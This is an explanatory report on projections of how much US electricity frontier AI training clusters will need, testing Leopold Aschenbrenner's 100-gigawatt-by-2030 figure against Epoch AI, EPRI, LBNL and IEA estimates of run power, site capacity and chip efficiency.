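# How much of US electricity frontier AI training clusters are projected to need

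## What a share of US electricity measures

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, by running very large numbers of specialized chips together, usually for months. This computation is called a training run, and the chips used for it are called a training cluster. Clusters need electricity for both chips and cooling, and developers have enlarged them year after year. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that a single cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

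Several organizations publish figures that readers compare with that one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the power of single training runs and single sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, projects the electricity use of all US data centers, as do Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, and the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their numbers can seem to conflict because they measure different things or because forecasters divided by different national totals.

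### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It measures power, the rate at which something uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity used over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW load that runs all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. US power plants produced roughly 4,250 TWh a year around 2024, so that load would use about 0.2% of US annual generation.

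That rule of thumb holds only for a load that runs all year. A cluster that drew 1 GW for a four-month training run and then stood idle would use 2.9 TWh, or about 0.07% of annual production. Owners rarely leave expensive chips idle, so the cluster may well use its full 8.76 TWh, but two thirds of that would go to work other than the training run.

### Output, capacity and the 2030 forecast

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes more than one total for national electricity generation. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts generation at 4,309 TWh in 2024 and 4,425 TWh in 2025, and forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026. The outlook also gives a lower 2026 forecast, almost 4,390 TWh, for the electric power sector alone. That sector consists of plants whose main business is selling electricity, so it excludes generators that factories and campuses run for themselves. On this narrower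 basis, EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) gives about 4,260 TWh for 2025.

Consumption is lower than generation because transmission and distribution lines lose some energy as heat. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts retail sales at 4,058 TWh in 2025. Sales make up most of consumption, and the rest is electricity that consumers generate and use themselves.

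Dividing a year's generation in terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average output in gigawatts. For 4,250 TWh the average is about 485 GW, and for 2025 it is about 505 GW. Generating capacity, the most that all plants could produce at once, is more than twice as large. The July 2026 edition of EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* lists 1,297 GW for April 2026. About 71 GW of this is batteries and pumped-storage hydropower, which only return electricity that other plants have generated.

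The gap between capacity and output is normal. Grid operators need plants in reserve for hot afternoons, when air conditioning raises demand, and some of these run only a few hours a day. Other plants stop for maintenance. Solar panels produce nothing at night. The sector's solar plants generated 290 TWh in 2025, an average of 33 GW, while their capacity had reached 151 GW by the end of the year. Across all plants, average output in 2025 was about 40% of year-end capacity (505 ÷ 1,279).

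The percentage depends a good deal on which total is used as the divisor. To illustrate this, the shares below come from dividing a steady load of 10 GW, or 87.6 TWh a year, by each total, and none is a published estimate.

| Divisor | TWh a year | GW | Share taken by a steady 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation around 2024 | 4,250 | 485 (average) | 2.1% |
| Generation in 2025 | 4,425 | 505 (average) | 2.0% |
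| Retail sales in 2025 | 4,058 | 463 (average) | 2.2% |
| Generating capacity, April 2026 | – | 1,297 (maximum) | 0.8% |
| Forecast consumption in 2030 | about 5,500 | 628 (average) | 1.6% |

The 0.8% figure differs from the others because it compares the load's use with what all power plants could produce in an hour at full capacity. Capacity matters for judging whether the grid can meet peak demand. Calculating the share of electricity a load consumes requires dividing by an annual amount.

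The last row has a different weakness because it rests on a forecast. LBNL's latest assessment, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projected that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of national consumption. It took the national figure from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). That figure is about 5,500 TWh (649 divided by 0.118), a third more than the country consumed in 2024. NERC compiles its outlook from the forecasts of utilities and grid operators, which may be too high. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) allowed for an error in either direction. ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group, called utility forecasts of large new loads opaque and cited a Grid Strategies finding that their data center portion is probably about 25 GW too high. If consumption in 2030 is lower than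 NERC's figure, the same 649 TWh will be a larger share.

In the high scenario for 2030 in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), data centers use about 790 TWh, which EPRI equates with 17% of US electricity. LBNL's upper bound is 843 TWh, which LBNL equates with 15.3%. LBNL's percentage is lower because EPRI's figures imply a national total of about 4,650 TWh (790 ÷ 0.17), roughly 850 TWh below NERC's. LBNL also divides all its scenarios by the same total, whereas EPRI's total rises with data center demand, growing 2% a year in the low scenario and 3.6% in the high one.

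### From the chips to the grid connection

A data center has several power ratings, and any of them may appear in a press release. A campus with 1,000 megawatts (1 GW) of IT power, the capacity its computing equipment needs, would be close in size to the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which had about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power that the computing equipment uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by its IT power, so at a PUE of 1.2, each watt of computing requires another 0.2 watts elsewhere in the building. Epoch AI estimates a site's total power by multiplying its IT power by a peak PUE, by default about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. At a PUE of 1.2, the example campus needs up to 1,200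 megawatts.

Averaged over a year, the overhead is usually smaller than at the peak, because cooling uses the most power in hot weather. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. Their average for all US data centers is 1.45, since many older buildings cool their equipment far less efficiently.

The servers do not draw their maximum all year either. In the LBNL model a server's average power depends on its utilization, meaning how intensively it computes on average as a percentage of its maximum:

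average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for training servers. For inference (running finished models for users), they assume only 20% in 2030, because companies must install enough servers for the busiest hours and much of that equipment is little used the rest of the time. In their reference case, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power.

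These assumptions give a rough estimate of the example campus's annual electricity use. If a working server draws its full rated power, which is an upper limit, a training server averages 84% of its rating (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and an inference server averages 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the campus were used only for training, it would draw about 962 megawatts on average (1,000 × 0.84 × 1.145) and use 8.4 TWh a year, about 0.2% of US generation. If it were used only for inference, it would draw about 412 megawatts and use 3.6 TWh, less than half as much.

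The inference figure is the less certain of the two. Smith and colleagues took their utilization rates from conversations with people in the industry and had almost no measurements to check them against. The 20% for idle power comes from measurements, but some experts they consulted suspected that commercial operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, which could raise idle power to 50% of the rating. The inference servers would then average 60% of their rated power instead of 36%.

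The last rating is the grid connection. A developer asks the utility for enough capacity to cover the whole facility at its peak, plus a design margin, so the example campus would request more than 1,200 megawatts. A connection also has a utilization, which is the average draw as a percentage of the maximum the connection allows. Smith and colleagues put it at around 50% across the industry, which they attribute to redundancy and maintenance, but they say the figure is poorly documented.

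For 2030, LBNL calculates the connections data centers would need from their projected electricity use of 649 TWh, which averages 74 GW over the year (649 ÷ 8.76). At 50% utilization, they would need 148 GW of connections (74 ÷ 0.5). Mistaking the 148 GW for continuous use would give about 1,300 TWh, double the projection. The industry is trying to raise utilization, and at 80%, 93 GW of connections would carry the same electricity. Electricity use can also change while connections stay the same. In one LBNL scenario, inference servers run under heavier load and idle at higher power, so data centers use 782 TWh, a fifth more than in the reference case, with the same equipment and the same 148 GW of connections.

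### Announced gigawatts

Most of the gigawatt figures in news reports are capacities, which overstate the electricity that data centers will use. Some projects never go ahead. In EPRI's high scenario, only 30% of the projects now in early planning are operating by 2030, and in its low scenario, a quarter of those in advanced planning are. Sites that do open fill up over several years, and EPRI says their peak demand typically stays well below the stated maximum. EPRI advises treating announced capacity as a "pipeline indicator", a sign of what developers are preparing to build.

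National totals show the same gap. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), EPRI's brief on its 2026 scenarios, estimates that US data centers had 35–44 GW of nominal IT capacity in 2024 and used 177–192 TWh. That is an average of 20–22 GW, roughly half the nominal capacity, even though the average includes cooling and the nominal capacity does not. For 2030 the brief projects 56–132 GW of capacity and 380–790 TWh of use, or 43–90 GW on average. That average is between two thirds and four fifths of capacity, so EPRI evidently expects data centers to use more of their capacity than they do now.

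The same forecast can therefore appear with two different gigawatt figures. EPRI's high scenario is 132 GW in the brief by Blanford and colleagues. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott 2026), a presentation by an EPRI vice president, lists it as 94 GW, which is close to the average draw. Both figures correspond to data centers using 17% of US electricity.

When a company announces only IT power, however, the facility's peak demand will be higher than the announced figure, by about a fifth at a PUE of 1.2.

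### What a projection counts

Projections of AI's electricity use measure one of four things. The narrowest is a single training run, which covers the chips working on one model, and their cooling, for as long as the computation lasts. A figure for one site covers a whole campus, where several users may be training models, running experiments and serving customers at the same time. A figure for all AI computing covers this work, including inference, at every company and site. A figure for all data centers adds the machines behind websites, cloud storage and business software. EPRI also includes cryptocurrency mining in this last category, while LBNL leaves it out.

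A site's power demand is a poor measure of a training run's power demand. Epoch AI cautions that a data center is not necessarily devoted to one run. A developer can also spread a run over several sites. For both reasons, the largest run may need more or less power than the largest campus.

The wider categories are many times larger. A joint study by EPRI and Epoch AI put the power demand of all US AI computing at about 5 GW in 2025 and possibly more than 50 GW by 2030, as Huq (2025) reported for S&P Global. LBNL estimates that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. EPRI attributes 15–25% of data center electricity to AI, or between 3 and 5.5 GW of LBNL's total, which is roughly consistent with the joint study's 5 GW. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 GW for one training cluster in 2030 is close to twice what EPRI and Epoch AI thought all US AI computing might need that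 year.

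## The argument for a 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030

Aschenbrenner's figure comes from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 and multiplies its size by about 3.2 each year (half an order of magnitude, or OOM), which makes it ten times larger every two years. He measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity, and allows about 1 kilowatt (kW) for each, including cooling and networking.

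| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Share of US generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 0.002% |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 0.02% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 2.1% |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 20.6% |

The chapter gives a percentage, "more than 20%", only for 2030. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, and Aschenbrenner divides this by annual US production of about 4,250 TWh. The shares in the other rows use the same production figure.

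Aschenbrenner calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers. He projects a 100 GW cluster by 2030 if the trend continues, but he does not argue that developers need one that large to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across intellectual work. He thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough.

### All AI computing

A separate table in the chapter covers AI computing worldwide. Aschenbrenner expects total investment in AI computing to double each year, which is slower than the growth of the largest cluster, and he gives the power required as a percentage of US electricity production. The last column below converts his percentages into gigawatts, using average US generation of 485 GW around 2024.

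| Year | Annual investment | Chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power as share of US production | Power in GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 97 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 |

He projected that one cluster would need the equivalent of 20% of US electricity production in 2030, and that all AI would need 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. It is easy to mistake 20% for the 2030 projection for all AI, which understates that projection fivefold. The percentages use US production only as a basis for comparison, so 100% does not mean that AI would consume all US electricity. A footnote adds that some of the computing will be in other countries.

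The percentages seem to count only the chips shipped in each year. At 1 kW each, the 100 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2028 would draw 100 GW, about 20% of US electricity. Chips from earlier years would still be running, so on his assumptions the total should be higher.

AI computing has so far grown at least as fast as projected in this table. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI data center capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, already above the table's 24 GW for 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast more than 28 GW of AI demand in the US alone by 2026, and Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, called that forecast very accurate. The AI developer Anthropic, which has an interest in more power plants being built, estimated in 2025 that the US industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. If the US has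 half of the world's AI computing, as Epoch AI assumes, 50 GW there means 100 GW worldwide, close to the table's 97 GW. Some of these figures are capacities, and average use would be lower.

Together, the two tables imply that the largest cluster's share of all AI power grows from 4% in 2026 (1 ÷ 24) to 10% in 2028 and 21% in 2030. Aschenbrenner explains that the industry may consolidate into a few leading developers. But he also expects inference to use a strong majority of chips, and thinks several companies could have giant clusters. If inference took 60% of the power in 2030, the largest cluster would need about half of the power left for training and experiments (21% ÷ 40%), unless it also served users.

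### Computing growth and the length of training runs

Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3x) a year. He applies the same rate to the size of the cluster, which is correct only if training runs stay the same length. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips to do the same number of calculations, and Epoch AI found that runs had been lengthening by 26–50% a year.

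On its own, this would make the estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents too high. But Epoch AI also found that training compute had grown four to five times a year, faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. Dividing that by the growth in run length shows that cluster capacity grew 2.7 to 4 times a year (4 ÷ 1.5 and 5 ÷ 1.26). His factor of 3.2 is within that range, so the two errors roughly cancel.

Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing at the same rate through 2030. More efficient algorithms have not slowed this growth in the past. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give developers another reason to scale up, because their training also benefits from more compute. Epoch AI expects training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, since many already take more than 100 days and developers want to try new ideas quickly. Cluster capacity would then have to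 grow by a factor of 3.3 to 4.5 a year, which would support Aschenbrenner's projection. Epoch AI also says that limits on run length could slow the growth of compute instead of leading developers to build bigger clusters.

### Power per H100-equivalent

The constant 1 kW makes much more difference to the result. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Aschenbrenner cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage. His 1 kW therefore allows for some improvement on the H100, but he uses the same figure for every year from 2022 to 2030. Over time, Epoch AI found, the leading AI chips have improved their energy efficiency by 40% a year, and a broader set of chips by 26%. With such gains, the calculation becomes:

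power in 2030 = power in 2022 × 10,000 ÷ (1 + yearly efficiency gain)⁸

At 40% a year, efficiency improves 14.8 times in eight years, and the 2030 cluster needs about 7 GW instead of 100 GW.

However, the 10 MW starting point looks too low. Aschenbrenner assumes the GPT-4 cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Nvidia rates the server version of the A100 at 400 watts, so the chips alone would need 10 MW (25,000 × 400 watts). If the chips used half of the cluster's power, as in his H100 figures, the cluster drew about 20 MW. The table below shows the 2030 cluster with each starting point. Only the 100 GW result is a published estimate, and the percentages are again based on 4,250 TWh.

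| Yearly efficiency gain | Starting from 10 MW | Starting from 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GW (20.6%) | 200 GW (41%) |
| 26% | 16 GW (3.2%) | 31 GW (6.5%) |
| 40% | 7 GW (1.4%) | 14 GW (2.8%) |

Aschenbrenner expected little improvement in energy efficiency because designers had already specialized chips for AI and moved to low-precision numbers, which take less energy to process. He thought that once those gains ran out, further progress would depend mainly on better manufacturing, which advances slowly. Cooling, networking and storage would also still need power. A year later, Epoch AI expected efficiency to keep improving at its past rate, partly because developers were still moving to lower precision.

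He also doubted that efficiency would reduce power use at all. After an unexpected breakthrough, he wrote, he would "expect the same power expenditure, just bigger OOM compute gains". On this view, developers obtain as much power as they can and use it all for computing. That is plausible, but the 100 GW estimate would then have to be based on how much money and electricity a developer can get, not on the growth of compute.

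Past growth falls between the two positions. Training compute grew by more than 3.2 times a year, so developers put some of the efficiency gains into larger runs. But the power of the largest runs grew only 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 20 MW in 2022 to 11 GW in 2030, which is within the 4–16 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for that year.

### A trillion dollars for one cluster

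At 2022 prices, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimates about $1 trillion because he assumes that the computation a dollar buys will increase by about 35% a year. In his projection, chips therefore do much more computation per dollar but no more per unit of energy, although past generations improved on both measures.

A 100 GW cluster built for $1 trillion in 2030 would cost $10 billion per gigawatt, which is implausibly low. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion for a peak load of 1.2 GW, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt. At this price, $1 trillion buys at most 30 GW, and a 100 GW cluster costs at least $3.3 trillion.

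Aschenbrenner argued that spending $1 trillion was plausible because every tenfold increase in AI investment had so far produced the necessary returns, and because a government might pay for reasons of national security. He also cited investment in Britain's railways, which between 1841 and 1850 totaled about 40% of the country's annual output. A similar share of US output would be about $11 trillion.

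Total spending has kept up with Aschenbrenner's projection of $500 billion of AI investment in 2026. In a 2026 update to its work on energy and AI, the IEA put capital expenditure by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion, though these totals include spending on things other than AI. A single $1 trillion cluster would still cost more than these companies together were expected to spend that year. The IEA also says that data center investment has outgrown what companies can finance from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on what investors expect to earn.

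### Location, running time and the national total

All 876 TWh would count toward US electricity use only if the whole cluster were in the country. Aschenbrenner wanted it there to protect the models from theft or seizure, but he warned that developers might go to the Middle East for power. Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers includes one such project, a 5 GW campus planned for the United Arab Emirates by 2030. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that spreading a cluster over many American sites would make it easier to power, but this would not change its share of US electricity.

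The estimate also requires the cluster to run at full power all year. Aschenbrenner assumed that data centers operate close to their maximum. If the servers averaged 84% of their rated power, as LBNL's assumptions for training imply, the cluster would use about 736 TWh a year, or 17% of US electricity production.

Finally, the 20.6% figure is the 2030 cluster's consumption as a share of production around 2024. LBNL uses a forecast of about 5,500 TWh for national consumption in 2030, which would make the share 16% (876 ÷ 5,500). But that forecast can hardly include the cluster's 876 TWh, because LBNL projects only 649 TWh for all US data centers that year. Adding the cluster's consumption to the forecast gives a total of 6,376 TWh and a share of 14%. Chip efficiency affects the result far more than any of these adjustments.

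### Supplying the cluster with natural gas

Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the largest constraint on supply and that the US could overcome it with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. Combined-cycle plants, which generate extra electricity from a gas turbine's exhaust heat, could turn that into 250 GW. He estimated that the 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, at just under $1,000 per kW, and take about two years to build. He thought the real obstacles were climate commitments and slow permitting.

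His arithmetic on the wells is imprecise. By his ratio of gas to power, 100 GW needs 14.4 billion cubic feet a day (36 × 100 ÷ 250), or 1,440 wells at the 0.01 billion he assumes for each. He says two new wells a month would then maintain production, but since he expects a well to yield 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, it would take about 22 (14.4 × 30 ÷ 20). Eight rigs could drill that many, and the Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, so his conclusion that the US has enough gas still holds.

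Delivering the gas can be harder. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), a survey for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a large data center in New Mexico for which local regulators blocked a pipeline permit. Oracle, the cloud company involved, sent the developer a force majeure notice in September 2026 and will delay its payments if the site does not open on time in 2028.

The power plants are the weakest part of the argument. Turbine orders rose 70% worldwide in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company's deliveries stretched into 2029 and that it planned to raise output to 24 GW a year by 2028. A 100 GW order would take all of that output for more than four years. A two-year schedule is therefore realistic only for a developer that already has its turbines.

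The IEA calculates that onsite generators need 30–70% more capacity than the demand they serve, because they have to supply a critical and variable load without help from the grid. A 100 GW cluster with its own power plants would therefore need 130–170 GW of capacity. The IEA expects data centers to have 15–27 GW of onsite gas power in 2030, mostly in the US, but only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. SemiAnalysis's *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic and raises the possibility of more than 40 GW of data centers with onsite power by 2028. Even that total, which covers every company, would be well short of 100 GW.

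Turbine supply is improving. The investment bank Jefferies says turbine makers are "increasingly not the primary bottleneck" because all three large manufacturers have announced expansions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Developers have also found substitutes. Liu cites a report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had installed eight generators made from aircraft engines at a site in Mississippi.

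Using the grid would avoid the overbuilding, but developers turned to onsite gas because grid connections are slow. The IEA adds that denser AI servers will test how quickly manufacturers can supply transformers and other electrical equipment.

Chips are another limit. Aschenbrenner expected memory and chip packaging to be the main near-term constraints on chip production, but thought they would be relatively easy to relieve. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, has since run short, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA concludes that such bottlenecks make very rapid growth less likely in the near term, though it sees more room for it after 2030. In its central projection, all the world's data centers together use 950 TWh in 2030, only slightly more than Aschenbrenner's one cluster would use.

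### Disagreement about power as a limit

Analysts disagree about how much of a constraint electricity is. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest limit on US computing capacity. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar warning from Goldman Sachs about the grid.

Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In a later Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) also concluded that US supply will "probably" keep up with demand from data centers.

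Ostrovsky's main reason is that energy costs little compared with chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that an H100 costs about $25,000 and draws 1,400 watts, which is about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1,230. If the price tripled, a year's electricity would still cost less than a sixth as much as the chip, so an operator can afford to pay much more for power that arrives sooner. Ostrovsky cites xAI as evidence that spending more can bring power sooner, because it used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 700 times as much power, and the number of turbines available would matter more than their price.

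Existing plants could also supply more power, because the grid has spare capacity except at peak times. Data centers could use it if they partially shut down when demand is highest. Ostrovsky estimates that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way would free 76 GW. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a Goldman Sachs analysis, gives a range of 76–126 GW for users able to pause for a few hours at a time. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy, and training in particular needs high, sustained power.

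Even this optimistic case does not cover Aschenbrenner's cluster. Ostrovsky considers demand of 100 GW for all US AI data centers at the end of the decade, with perhaps 10 GW for training a frontier model. Aschenbrenner projects that AI computing worldwide will need about 485 GW by then. If half of that were in the US, the country would have to supply more than twice as much as Ostrovsky expects.

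## The largest training runs: forecasts and what has been built

Like Aschenbrenner before them, Epoch AI and EPRI have projected the power needed for the largest single training run. Their August 2025 report, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence*, forecasts 4–16 GW for 2030.

A 4–16 GW cluster running all year would use 35–140 TWh, or 0.8–3.3% of the roughly 4,250 TWh that US power plants produced around 2024. EPRI calculates that training runs will last about 200 days by 2030 if they lengthen by 15% a year. At the same power, a 200-day run would use 19–77 TWh, or 0.5–1.8% of US production.

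These conversions are upper limits because the forecast is for peak power. The paper cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average. It also puts the top of the range at "over 1%" of US generating capacity, not annual production.

### How the forecast works

The forecast rests on one formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

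Compute has grown by a factor of about 4 a year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, so power should have grown by a factor of about 2.27 a year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4). The power of the largest runs actually grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW, and the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI used to train Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

| Yearly growth | Past | Assumed to 2030 |
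|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 times |
| Chip efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2 times | 2.2–2.9 times |

The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of the two past rates. The higher one also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which could double efficiency over five years. Run length grows more slowly than before, partly because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a run lasting more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later and finished at the same time.

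Epoch AI drew values for the three inputs at random many times and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The projection starts from a trend line that reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives 9.5 GW at the median rate, 4 GW at 2.2 times a year, and 16 GW at 2.9.

The range is wide mainly because small differences in yearly growth compound. It would be wider if it also allowed for uncertainty in the starting point, since Grok 3's 150 MW was well above the trend line. Starting from 150 MW, the same growth rates lead to 8–31 GW.

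Epoch AI considers the limit on run length the main reason power might grow faster than in the past. If the limit slows the growth of compute instead, power would keep growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which leads to the bottom of the range.

The most important omission is limits on power supply, which EPRI and Epoch AI did not model in detail. They were unsure whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030 even if developers wanted one. In an earlier study of such bottlenecks, Epoch AI concluded that compute could keep growing fourfold each year through 2030, which would require more than 5 GW for the largest run. At the current pace, a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and EPRI and Epoch AI were also unsure whether better models would earn enough to justify that.

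A different method gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI researchers collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that the power demand of the largest had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW, according to a summary of their work republished by Human Progress.

### Why the forecast is so far below 100 GW

Epoch AI and EPRI expect compute to grow faster than Aschenbrenner does, so compute growth does not explain the gap. If power grew in proportion to compute, their trend would take it from 80 MW to 105 GW by the start of 2030 (0.08 × 4.2⁵), almost exactly his figure.

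Longer runs cut that in half, to about 52 GW (1.15⁵ is 2.0). More efficient chips then reduce it by a factor of four to eight (1.33⁵ and 1.52⁵), to 6–13 GW. Chip efficiency, which Aschenbrenner holds constant, therefore explains most of the gap.

Some of the difference may come from the dates. The range covers five years of growth, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. If Aschenbrenner's figure is for late 2030, another year of growth would raise the comparable range to 9–48 GW, and even the top of that range is less than half of his projection.

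### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table compares the largest site in each year with the cluster Aschenbrenner forecast. His figures include cooling, so the last column shows IT power multiplied by a PUE of 1.2.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's cluster | Largest site | IT power | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
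| 2024 | 0.1 GW | Google, Papillion | 0.24 GW | 0.28 GW |
| 2026 | 1 GW | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1.04 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin (planned) | 2.26 GW | 2.7 GW |

His projection for 2026 was accurate. New Carlisle, an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest site in the ranking Epoch AI published on November 6. Another edition of Epoch AI's dataset gives a higher estimate, 1,246 MW of IT power, for Colossus 2, the Memphis site that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

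His projection for 2028 looks much too high. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, would have little more than a quarter of the power he projected.

Aschenbrenner was right about how fast the largest clusters would grow in computing capacity, but he wrongly expected their power to grow equally fast. He had assumed that computing capacity would grow 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI found that from August 2024 to mid-2026, the record for computing capacity at one site grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, while the record for IT power grew only 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months.

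Growth in the power of the largest sites may now be slowing. Expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the trend into early 2027, but the three record sites planned for 2028 have about half the power expected from the trend. When Epoch AI fitted a line that could change slope, growth fell from a factor of 2.3 a year to 1.5 a year for the planned sites.

Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. The past trend rests on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and each power estimate has only an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also lists a planned site only once construction has started. Its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a campus that opens in late 2028 could be missing from the list today. However, that campus would have to be more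 than three times as large as any project now under construction to match Aschenbrenner's 10 GW.

If the largest site's IT power grew by a factor of 1.5–2.3 a year from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW, it would reach about 4–15 GW at the start of 2030, close to the range that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for the largest run. A site's total power would have to triple every year for four years, starting from 1.24 GW, to reach 100 GW by late 2030.

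### Power per H100-equivalent at real sites

The same data can be used to test Aschenbrenner's assumption of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table uses a single edition of Epoch AI's dataset from late 2026. The last two columns are calculated from its estimates, again with a PUE of 1.2.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power each | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW | 1.01 kW |
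| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | 1.52 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | 0.97 kW |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW | 1.05 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW | 0.99 kW |

For 2026, 1 kW is a good estimate. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, needs 50% more. A PUE of 1.4 would raise the figure for Colossus 2 to 1.18 kW.

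The error comes from keeping the figure constant. Colossus 1, the Memphis site that opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, had 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kW per chip. About two years later, Colossus 2 needs 0.84 kW for the computing capacity of one H100, an improvement of roughly 25% a year. That is close to the slower of the two past efficiency rates. It excludes any gain from training at lower precision, because Epoch AI compares all chips at 8 bits.

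If an H100-equivalent needs 1 kW in 2026 and efficiency improves by 26–40% a year, it will need 0.26–0.40 kW in 2030. Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents would then draw 26–40 GW, or 5–8% of US production around 2024. Applying the same rates from 2022 gives a lower figure, because efficiency improved more slowly than that between 2022 and 2026.

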